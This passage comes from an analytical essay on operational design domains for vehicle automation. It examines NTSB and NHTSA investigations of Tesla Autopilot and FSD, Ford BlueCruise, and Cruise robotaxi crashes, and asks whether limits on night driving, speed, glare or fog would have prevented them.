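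Position and shape may have mattered more in particular crashes. The Culver City and Williston cars both had Tesla's first-generation Autopilot hardware, and NHTSA had found that the Williston car's camera chip relied on images of vehicles from behind. A fire engine parked diagonally shows a corner and part of one side. A crash attenuator truck is seen from behind, but its rear is mostly a cushion and a large panel of lights. These are reasonable suspicions, but no test has isolated either factor.

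### Whether the entry for special vehicles would have helped

The British list has an entry for special vehicles, so the taxonomy includes something close to what the car hit, which it did not in the Williston crash. A writer going through the list would have had to decide whether Autopilot could cope with a fire engine.

Excluding special vehicles from the ODD would have achieved little by itself. Emergency vehicles can stop on any motorway without notice, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by choosing in advance which roads the car may use. The car would have to detect the fire engine to know that it had left its ODD, and it failed to detect the fire engine in time. With live warnings from the emergency services, the car could hand over to the driver before some stopped vehicles came into view, but the warnings would come too late for others, such as a police car that has just pulled up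 behind a breakdown.

The "special vehicles" entry might have been more useful as a prompt for testing, but a tester who reads it may think first of an ambulance approaching with its siren on, and check whether the car gives way. The entry has no separate value for a special vehicle parked across a lane. The entry for stationary vehicles is closer to the likely cause, and a tester who combined the two entries would have arrived at a scenario like the Culver City crash. Excluding stationary vehicles from the ODD would also have been impractical, since it would have ruled out any road where traffic might queue or a car might break down.

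No other standard attribute is a good substitute. A ban on using Autopilot at night would have prevented most of the original 11 crashes, but it would also have ruled out using Autopilot for any night-time motorway journey, and it would not have applied to the Culver City crash. A lower maximum speed would have given the software more time and made the collisions less severe, but at Culver City the Tesla was travelling at only 21 mph when the fire engine came into view, and it still did not brake.

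## Ford BlueCruise, 2024: stopped cars at night

After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using Level 2 systems in conditions the systems were not designed for. Ford was not one of the six because it had no such system at the time, but when it released BlueCruise in 2021, the software allowed the hands-free mode only on approved motorways. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in that mode hit stationary cars at night on approved motorways, and three people died.

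### Road approval enforced by map

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two modes. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph, and only on roads that Ford calls Blue Zones. These are limited-access highways that have been mapped in detail and have lane widths and curves within set limits. According to InsideEVs, Ford claims Blue Zones make up 97% of the controlled-access highways in the US and Canada, or more than 130,000 miles.

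A driver can use the hands-required mode on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph, but must keep applying some force to the steering wheel. In both modes, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head.

Both crashes happened in Blue Zones, and both cars had the latest available map. Ford had not excluded darkness or roadworks, and both cars were travelling below 80 mph. The crashes were therefore within the limits the software enforced, although both drivers were exceeding the legal speed limit.

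### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E was heading east in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70 mph. It hit the back of a stopped 1999 Honda CR-V at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Mach-E nor its driver had braked or steered away.

The weather was clear and the road was dry, straight and lit by street lamps. The NTSB calculated that the view ahead was clear for about 396 m, a distance the Ford would cover in 12 seconds at its speed. Braking at 0.5 g, the Ford would have needed about 114 m to stop. About 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. The NTSB concluded that her car had not hidden the Honda from the Ford, so this was not a cut-out crash like the one at Culver City.

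The Honda probably had some lights on when it was hit. Police video shows its tail lights on and a hazard light flashing after the crash, and a stretched bulb filament indicates that a brake or parking light was on at impact. But the driver who swerved did not recall any lights, and the Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The board could not establish why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is intoxicated.

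The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen except for three glances at the road, which lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software alerted a driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance of 0.2 seconds at the road restarted the count, so it rated him attentive. He had received two alerts earlier in the last 30 seconds, and the board estimated that he had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of those seconds.

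The forward sensors' readings are unknown because the module that should have stored them recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module may have lost power. Data from another module show only that the car never requested emergency braking.

### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E was heading north in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Roadworks had reduced the limit from 55 to 45 mph, and the car was doing 72. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed two men, one standing beside the Elantra and the other getting out of it.

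The road had street lamps, but the crash happened between two of them, where there was little direct light. The Elantra's engine was idling. Its tail lights appear bright in the Ford's camera images, though the NTSB could not tell whether they were on or reflecting the Ford's headlights. A passing driver remembered a stopped sedan with its hazard lights flashing.

This time the module worked and stored two seconds of data from before the impact. It recorded only the vehicle that the software classified as ahead in the lane.

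| Seconds before impact | What the combined camera and radar data showed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0 | Same vehicle, confidence 0; the software had just requested a collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had swerved around the stopped cars. For about a second after that, the software registered nothing in the lane, even though the Elantra was there. The software needed a confidence of 5 to brake. The camera alone never detected a threat, so the board thought the late detection had probably come from radar. By then, stopping in 15 m would have taken about 3.5 g, several times what tyres can deliver.

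The curve and crest of the road limited the view of the Elantra to about 160 m. From 71 mph, a car braking at 0.5 g needs 103 m to stop, which leaves 57 m, or 1.8 seconds, to recognise the hazard. From 45 mph it needs 41 m, which leaves almost six seconds. The Genesis blocked the view for part of that time, but the board could not determine how long, so this crash may have been a cut-out.

The board estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. The monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact. An image from its camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person look at a phone held there in a similar Mach-E, the system classified his gaze as on the road.

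### What Ford said about stationary vehicles

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise, PE24-012, on 25 April 2024. On 17 January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA25-001, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es of model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the opening summary of that analysis, reports that Ford designed its cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car was travelling at 62 mph or more, because of the risk of false detections at long distances. The NTSB gives the threshold as 65 mph. Neither agency explains the difference, but both cars were travelling above 70 mph, which exceeds either threshold.

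Ford gave the usual reason for discounting stationary objects, and added that a faster car has to start braking from further away, where the sensors are more likely to pick out the wrong object. Ford told the NTSB that it had balanced missed vehicles against unnecessary braking, and that it believed its approach was consistent with the industry's. For this purpose, a stationary vehicle was one that the sensors had never registered as moving.

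Above the threshold, only automatic emergency braking (AEB) could have stopped the car. According to the manual, AEB could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach. But Ford told the board that it would not expect current AEB systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake in conditions like these, citing high speed, a stationary vehicle, other vehicles manoeuvring nearby and darkness. The Mach-E had done well in three organisations' independent tests with a stopped vehicle, but none of those tests was run above 50 mph, so they could not have revealed the problem.

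The manual also did not tell owners that, above the threshold speed, cruise control would ignore a stationary car. It did warn that the car might fail to detect vehicles without tail lights at night, and that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system.

The agency had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, covering both BlueCruise and Ford's hands-on system. Besides the two fatal crashes, four were frontal collisions with a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object, and two of those involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise. In many of the other reports, drivers said that cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they had to brake hard or automatic emergency braking (AEB) had activated. AEB evidently responded to some of these vehicles.

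NHTSA concluded that limits on detecting stationary vehicles at motorway speeds and at night appeared to be factors in the collisions. It set out to examine those limits and drivers' ability to respond when the system reached them, whereas in the Tesla case it had treated weak driver engagement as the defect. In June 2025 it sent Ford further questions in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), which still listed four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise, two of them fatal. No recall or closing report is known to have followed.

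### What the road limit achieved

The NTSB called the map restriction beneficial because it did not rely on drivers to obey a manual. The restriction excludes most crossing traffic, and a similar one would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on the road at Williston.

Limiting a driving system to motorways removes one hazard but does nothing about stopped cars, which can appear on any motorway. A stopped car is also more dangerous there than on a city street, because traffic is faster and drivers don't expect it. BlueCruise's approved roads were also where drivers were most likely to exceed the speed above which its cruise control ignored stationary vehicles, so the restriction moved more of its use into those conditions.

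If these two roads had lost their approval, both drivers could still have used the hands-required mode, which relied on the same cruise control and sensors. Having to keep a hand on the wheel might have made them more attentive, but the car would have been no better at detecting the Honda or the Elantra.

The map also covered temporary conditions less fully than the road itself. In Philadelphia it still listed the old limit of 55 mph, not the roadworks limit of 45 mph. Roadworks did not switch off the hands-free mode unless they closed or narrowed lanes too far, and the 11-foot lanes were wide enough. An optional function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, could adjust the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above it. The board inferred that this function was off because 72 mph was more than 20 mph over the 45 mph limit. This inference assumes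 the camera had read the roadworks signs. If the software had used the map's 55 mph limit instead, 72 mph would have been within the tolerance.

### Whether Ford should have excluded the night

Illumination is a standard attribute in ODD taxonomies, and both crashes happened after dark. A ban on using BlueCruise at night, in either mode, would have covered both. Ford had some reason to consider such a ban, since it listed darkness among the conditions in which it did not expect AEB to work at high speed.

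Darkness is a poor description of the hazard, though. Above the threshold, cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles by day or night. Darkness affected only the backup, AEB, and nobody has published a daytime repeat of either crash to show by how much. The Tesla at Culver City also hit a stationary vehicle, a fire engine, in the morning.

"Night" is also a poor stand-in for "unlit stationary car". Both roads had street lamps, so a rule that banned only unlit roads would have allowed both journeys. Both cars that were hit probably had some lights on. The British list has no entry for whether a stationary vehicle's lights are on, and as with fire engines, a car would have to detect the stationary vehicle before it could apply such a limit.

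A night ban would stop drivers from using BlueCruise even on a winter commute at six in the evening, but they would keep automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which work without it. The NTSB cited a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, which found that Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance functions. If the same is true of Fords, drivers would lose some convenience but little safety under a night ban.

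Speed, also a standard attribute, is the better candidate for the missing condition because Ford's software already had a figure for it. ISO allows one attribute to depend on another, so Ford could have specified a lower maximum speed in darkness instead of excluding darkness.

| Possible limit on BlueCruise | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Ordinary driving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use at night | Applies | Applies | All journeys after dark |
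| No use on unlit roads at night | Does not apply | Does not apply | Many rural motorways after dark |
| No use in roadworks | Does not apply | Applies | Stretches under repair |
| At most 60 mph at night | Applies | Applies | Keeping up with fast traffic after dark |

At 60 mph, the system's design would have let cruise control respond to a stationary car. Whether it would have done so is uncertain, because the sensors still had to recognise the car as a hazard, and no test of the Mach-E with a stopped vehicle had gone that fast. But the software would have had more time, and a collision would have been less severe. In the board's example for San Antonio, if AEB had begun braking 146 feet (44.5 m) from the Honda, the car would have hit it at about 39 mph instead of 74. Citing another study, the board put the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74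 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

A lower speed limit is also risky, because a car doing 60 where others do 75 may be hit from behind. A maker could reduce that risk by applying the limit only at night, when traffic is usually lighter, or by letting the car exceed it only when the driver's hands are on the wheel. A night ban is therefore defensible as a precaution but too broad, and a speed limit based on what the sensors can do would have addressed the cause more directly.

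A US federal standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 will require AEB on most new light vehicles to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph from September 2029. The NTSB says this applies in darkness too. Between 62 and 90 mph, AEB must activate but isn't required to reduce speed, so a car could meet the standard and still hit a stopped car at 75 mph.

### Probable causes and Ford's response

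The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. The contributing factors it named were the inability of the Ford's systems to detect and respond to a stationary vehicle and the Honda's position in the lane, possibly due to its driver's impairment. The probable-cause statements for Williston, Delray Beach, Tempe and Culver City had not mentioned a detection failure in this way.

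The board attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. Its statement does not mention the sensors, although the evidence that they failed is much stronger than in the San Antonio crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

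The board asked Ford to make BlueCruise in new vehicles work only when automatic emergency braking is on, because drivers could switch the braking off. It also asked Ford to set speed tolerances that reflect the system's capabilities and the complexity of the road, and to use driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and can recognise a phone held in the line of sight. It asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what a system can do. It did not recommend excluding night driving.

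Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to a report carried by the Texas television station KVIA. Ford's statement about defects is compatible with the board's findings, because the cruise control had worked as Ford designed it to. Jacobs reported in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford had also told NHTSA that its safeguards worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse.

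Ford had evidence of such inattention before it sold the system. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* cites confidential company documents from 2018 and 2019 showing that some drivers in Ford's research stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford said it had since improved the displays and alerts, and that attentive drivers were safer with the technology than without it. It pointed to more than half a billion miles of use.

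The mileage means little without a reliable count of crashes, and Ford had no dependable way to get one. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

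## Two cases in which the condition was one that ODDs list: worn lane markings, and glare, fog and dust

The standard list of attributes had no entry for the features that the software failed to handle at Williston and Tempe. It does have entries for lane markings, fog and dust, and a writer can describe glare by giving the sun's height and direction. Two US investigations concern Tesla crashes in these conditions, so a missing entry cannot be the main explanation for them.

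### Mountain View, March 2018

At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, a 2017 Tesla Model X was heading south on US 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the layout. The Tesla was in the second lane from the left, a carpool lane that continued along US 101. The lane to its left exited to State Route 85. Between the two lanes was a gore, a triangle of plain paving with a white line along each side. The gore was 192 m long and widened to 5.3 m at the far end, where a crash attenuator, a cushion that collapses on impact, shielded the end of a concrete barrier.

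The Tesla steered into the gore and hit the attenuator at 70.8 mph, where the limit was 65. Its 38-year-old driver died in hospital.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to attenuator | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | More than 171 m | The car followed another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, about 25 m behind it |
| 5.9 | 171 m | Autosteer turned the steering wheel 5.6° to the left, towards the gore |
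| 3.9 | 114 m | The car was centred in the gore at 61.9 mph. With no vehicle detected ahead, it began to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 | 0 m | Impact at 70.8 mph |

The car gave no warning in those last seconds, and the driver neither braked nor steered. A game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use suggested that he was playing it.

### Why the steering followed the wrong line

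The line on the right of the gore, which was also the left edge of the Tesla's lane, had faded along the first half of the gore. The line on the far side was easier to see. Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had probably lost its prediction of the lane briefly, picked up the stronger line, or both.

GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the investigation, adds that the software regained a "right high-confidence lane line" about 3.5 seconds before impact. By then the car was already in the gore, tracking the lines on both sides of it. Software that looks for a strip of road between two white lines would have found one there. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 2.2 m across where the car first centred itself, barely wider than the car, and reached the width of an ordinary lane some 66 m before the attenuator.

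The evidence that worn paint caused the steering error is reasonable but incomplete. The NTSB said the exact reason was unknown and blamed the limitations of Tesla's image-processing software. Nobody has published a test of the same software on the same road with fresh paint.

The driver's experience suggests that something about the place caused the crash. Four days earlier he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". In 15 days of data from his morning commutes, investigators found two similar movements to the left, on 27 February and 19 March. The data had no satellite positions, so they inferred the location from his routine. But if the worn line alone had been enough to make the car drift, it should have drifted on most mornings. More likely, the paint was close to the limit of what the software could use, and small differences in light or traffic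 determined whether the car drifted on a given day.

Low sun may have been one of those differences. It was 26.5° above the horizon and about 6° to the left of the camera's line of sight. When investigators drove through at about the same hour four days later, they noticed minor glare but could easily see the lines. They could not determine how the light had affected the camera, and no published image answers that question, either for this crash or for the bright sky that Tesla blamed in 2016.

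Human drivers had trouble at this junction too. The attenuator had been damaged at least 12 times since January 2006 and had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit attenuator in the district. A Toyota Prius had crushed it 11 days before the Tesla crash. The layout was probably confusing in itself, and the worn lane line made it worse.

### Why the car did not stop for the attenuator

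The faded line explains the car's path, but the collision also required a separate failure, in which the car did not respond to a large object straight ahead.

As in the Williston crash, Tesla had designed automatic emergency braking (AEB) to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed it to detect an attenuator. NHTSA did not require this either, since its tests used only vehicles as targets and ran at no more than 45 mph. Cruise control also relied on detecting a vehicle and, as in the Culver City crash, accelerated when it had none to follow.

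The Tesla had room to stop when it began to accelerate. It was 114 m from the obstacle, and a car braking at 0.5 g from 61.9 mph (27.7 m/s) needs 78 m to stop. If it had held that speed instead of accelerating, it would have had about 1.3 seconds to detect the obstacle before it had to brake.

The standard lists include road edges, but that category is much broader than an attenuator at the end of a barrier. Excluding attenuators from an ODD would make little sense because they are ordinary motorway equipment. The remedy is to improve object and event detection and response (OEDR), and the NTSB took this approach when it asked NHTSA to add roadside safety hardware and crossing vehicles to its collision-avoidance tests.

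The NTSB also concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. The Prius driver had survived hitting it at more than 75 mph. The highway patrol had not reported the damage from that crash, and the state replaced the unit three days after the Tesla hit it.

### A limit stated in words

Before a driver could use Autosteer for the first time, Tesla showed a warning on the car's screen against using it on highways with lane markings that were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". US 101 was the type of road Tesla intended Autosteer for, but the line at the gore had faded. The crash therefore happened on a short stretch that was outside Tesla's stated limits.

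A car travelling at 65 mph covers half the length of the gore, 96 m, in 3.3 seconds. To obey Tesla's limit on Autosteer use, a driver would have had to judge how worn the lane markings ahead were at motorway speed and switch off Autosteer for those few seconds. This driver knew about the problem at this gore, but a driver new to the road would have had little warning.

At Mountain View, the software applied the same looser rule as at Williston, requiring only markings that it could detect. It was supposed to tell the driver that Autosteer was unavailable if the camera data became inadequate. But detecting some paint is a much weaker condition than reliably detecting the correct line, and the software continued because it had detected some.

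In June 2018, Tesla released an update that immediately alerted drivers whose hands were off the wheel if the software detected unusual lane lines, or if it found no valid lane and no vehicle ahead. The second alert would have had little chance to help at Mountain View. The car still detected a vehicle ahead until 3.9 seconds before impact and confidently detected a lane line again at 3.5 seconds, so the conditions for that alert could have been met for only about 0.4 seconds. The first alert might have sounded earlier, but only if the software had classed the lines as unusual. The NTSB did not know whether the update would have prevented the crash.

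In its statement of probable cause, the board first cited Autopilot steering into the gore "due to system limitations", then the driver's failure to respond. Based on four Tesla crashes, it expected more crashes outside the ODD unless Tesla restricted where drivers could use Autopilot. The board classed Tesla's response to its 2017 recommendation on enforcing such limits as unacceptable. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, its foreseeable misuse and drivers' ability to use it outside its ODD together posed an unreasonable risk.

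Those criticisms fit the Williston and Delray Beach crashes better than the one in Mountain View. A rule limiting Autopilot to motorways would still have allowed it on this part of US 101. A useful limit would have had to cover the condition of one painted line. Maps of road types do not show that condition, and it changes as the paint wears. California repainted the lines after the crash and added chevrons inside the gore in July 2018. Tesla said that chevrons would not have changed how the car's software behaved that morning.

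The car could have used a map and its satellite position to require hands on the wheel before every motorway divide, without having to assess the lane markings. At the time, Autopilot let this driver keep his hands off the wheel for up to three minutes. On both earlier mornings, the car had detected his hands on the wheel, and he had steered back within two seconds. With this requirement, drivers would have lost a few seconds of hands-off driving at each exit.

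### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that also handles city streets, but it is still Level 2. It now relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras are no longer working well enough and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24-031 on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in one crash, and the other three involved Model 3s. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023.

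When the agency closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026, the case included nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA's main finding in the closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), was that the software had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

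The summary mentions glare and airborne obscurants, such as dust, but does not match each crash to a condition, so it is unclear how many happened in glare. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla could not identify all crashes consistently, given limitations in its data and labelling, and NHTSA suspected under-reporting. Human drivers also crash in low sun and fog, and nine crashes are not enough to tell whether FSD does worse than they do without a figure for the distance driven in such conditions. The crashes do show that the warning system did not work reliably.

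### Tesla's response and the state of the inquiry

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been in the cars at the time. The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

During an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also claimed that a technique it called direct photon counting eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. If the term means that the software uses the image sensor's raw readings, the technique could preserve faint differences in brightness that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail where the sun had pushed the sensor to its maximum reading. Tesla may well have reduced the effect of glare, but no published test shows that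 it eliminated it.

NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26-002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, the same day it closed the preliminary evaluation. In the opening summary, the agency adds six recent incidents for review and extends its concern to both the original and updated versions of Tesla's warning system. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

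NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests on 2 July 2026. Most answers were due on 12 August, but the *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on individual crashes and software changes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, describes the analysis as continuing. No recall or formal defect finding is known to have followed.

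### Which step failed

An adequate list of attributes can still fail to prevent a crash if the maker sets no limit on a condition, sets one without enforcing it, or tries to enforce it in a car that cannot measure the condition. Before the Mountain View crash, Tesla had set a limit but had not defined "faded" in measurable terms. It had also left it to drivers to heed its warning about slippery roads.

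FSD's limits are harder to identify. The 2017 manual for the Mountain View car warned that bright light and poor visibility could impair Autosteer, but Tesla's later public statements about FSD gave a different impression. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists several of these statements and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla stated that the system could drive in "whiteout conditions". An owner who believed these statements would not have considered glare a limit.

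Even so, Tesla had built software to detect poor visibility, which suggests that its engineers regarded the condition as a limit. The main failure in the FSD crashes was therefore in measurement. The car usually detected poor visibility too late for the driver to act, or not at all.

The agency's own definition of reduced visibility shows how hard it is to measure. In its requests, the term means circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain or darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. This definition describes the effect on a particular system, whereas the British taxonomy describes fog by visibility in metres and the sun by its angle. A limit in physical units is easier to write down and test than one based on the effect, which is closer to the danger but requires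 the car to judge its own performance.

### What it takes to turn glare into a limit

An ODD attribute can stop a car only if the software can compare a measured value with a threshold. "No use in glare" specifies neither a value to measure nor a threshold. A maker could start with the position of the sun, which a car can calculate from its clock, satellite positioning and heading.

Suppose the system switches off whenever the sun is less than 15° above the horizon and within 20° of the direction of travel. At Mountain View's latitude, around the equinox, the sun takes about 76 minutes after sunrise to reach 15°. Someone driving due east would lose the system throughout, even under thick cloud or in the shadow of a hill. The rule would still have allowed Autopilot during the Mountain View crash, when the sun was at 26.5°. A 30° limit would have ruled it out then, but would also have kept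 the system off for the eastbound driver for about two hours.

The sun's position is easy to measure but only loosely related to what the camera can detect. Measuring the image would be more direct. Light scattered in the lens and windscreen spreads a haze over the picture, which reduces contrast. If an object has brightness Lₒ and its background L_b, the contrast is

C = |Lₒ − L_b| ÷ L_b.

A haze of brightness V adds equally to both. The difference between them stays the same, but the contrast falls to

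C = |Lₒ − L_b| ÷ (L_b + V).

In an invented example, the background has a brightness of 5,000 units and a pedestrian in grey has a brightness of 2,500, so the contrast is 0.5. Haze that adds 20,000 units to both reduces the contrast to 2,500 ÷ 25,000, or 0.1. If the software needs a contrast of at least 0.15, it misses the pedestrian. In the same haze, it would detect someone in black, with a brightness of 500, because the contrast would be 0.18.

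The maker therefore has to decide what the car must detect through glare before choosing a threshold for it. The system could tolerate at most about 11,700 units of haze for the pedestrian in grey, but about 1,700 for someone in a paler coat with a brightness of 4,000. An ODD can describe glare, but the right threshold depends on the colour of a pedestrian's coat, which the standard lists leave out.

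The car must measure the haze, but its camera records only the haze and the scene combined. An empty road and a road where glare has hidden a pedestrian can produce similar images. Software can look for indirect signs, such as lane lines that fade or a tracked vehicle that disappears when it had nowhere to go. A vehicle that the cameras never detected provides no such sign.

Radar would help, because sunlight does not affect it and fog affects it much less than it affects a camera. If the radar registered a vehicle where the cameras found nothing, that would suggest the cameras had missed it. This check would be less reliable for stopped cars, because radar has difficulty with stationary objects. NHTSA asked what role each of Tesla's sensors had played since 2020. It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered relevant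 to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document's contents are not public.

Any such check also has to leave time for a response. NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver or disengage. Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) comes round a bend into low sun. If the software needs one second to confirm the problem and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to the alert, the car covers 73 m before anyone brakes. It needs another 86 m to stop at 0.5 g. A pedestrian standing 120 m beyond the bend would be in danger even though the warning system had worked. If the car slowed automatically as soon as the image deteriorated, braking would not have to wait for the driver to react.

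A more sensitive threshold would also save time, but it would produce more false alarms. Drivers who get an alert every sunny morning may learn to ignore it. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded FSD from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla had tested the effect on drivers. It also asked how often the detection software had been right and wrong, and how many examples of glare, fog and dust its training data contained.

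A threshold is easier to set for fog, because fog density can be expressed as a meteorological optical range, M. The contrast of a dark vehicle against the horizon at distance d falls by a factor of about e^(−3d/M). Suppose the vehicle has a contrast of 0.5 in clear air, and the software needs a contrast of 0.15 and takes half a second to react. At 65 mph, the car needs 101 m to react and stop at 0.5 g, which requires an optical range of about 250 m. At 30 mph, it needs 25 m, which requires a range of about 62 m. The limit should therefore depend on speed, and a car entering fog could often slow down instead of switching the system off. It would still have to estimate the optical range from its own camera images, because ordinary cars have no instrument that measures it.

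## Driverless taxis of Cruise and Waymo, 2023 to 2026: bending buses, towed trucks, poles and chains

In the Tesla and Ford crashes, a driver was responsible for watching the road, and investigators could name the driver's inattention as a cause. Cruise, which General Motors controlled, and Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, ran taxis with nobody at the wheel. Both used Level 4 systems, whose software confined the cars to streets and conditions that the companies had approved, so no passenger could take one outside its declared limits.

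Most of the evidence comes from recall reports that the two companies filed with NHTSA. The recalls were software updates to cars the companies owned, usually completed before filing. In the reports on the collisions below, the companies gave no answer under "Description of the Cause" and explained the mechanism in a few sentences under the description of the defect, without sensor data. Their accounts are therefore less well supported than the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash, which drew on the car's log. The companies did not attribute any collision in these filings to a car leaving its approved area or conditions.

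### A bus that bends in the middle

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a city bus at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. It had pulled out from a stop into the car's lane and then stopped, behaviour that Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* called reasonable and predictable.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the error needed three conditions:

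1. The car had initially perceived both sections of the bus.
2. The rear section then hid the front section completely.
3. The bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing.

In that situation the software could treat the hidden front section as still moving forward and predict that the rear section would follow it. The rear section was visibly slowing, but the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section, which its sensors could no longer detect, and braked too late.

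The software had correctly recognised an articulated bus, and that recognition led to the wrong prediction. If the car had not detected the front section, it would probably have treated the rear as an ordinary vehicle and braked when it slowed.

A short delay in braking is enough to cause such a collision. Suppose a bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared while a car behind it holds its speed. After 2.2 seconds the car is travelling 10 mph faster than the bus, and the gap between them has shrunk by 5 metres.

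Cruise said that its cars met buses like this every day and had driven over 1 million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. But the company had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so its cars may have driven some of those miles before then. Even if they drove them all afterwards, one collision in 1 million miles is statistically consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from one in 180,000 miles to one in 40 million. Cruise also said that its simulations showed a repeat was extremely unlikely. It installed new software on all its vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash.

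The nearest entry in an ODD taxonomy is the type of road user, which would have led a writer to consider buses in general. The planned British extension for types of motor vehicle might prompt someone to consider articulated buses. That would be a good reason to test them, although the tester would still have to think of hiding the front section. Even if a writer had correctly confirmed in December 2022 that Cruise's cars could follow articulated buses, the same ODD would have been misleading a month later because the cars' software had changed.

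Cruise could have prevented the crash by removing streets with articulated buses from its map, since buses follow fixed routes. But cities tend to use their longest buses on their busiest streets, where many taxi passengers also want to go, so this limit would have made the service much less useful.

### A pedestrian thrown into the lane

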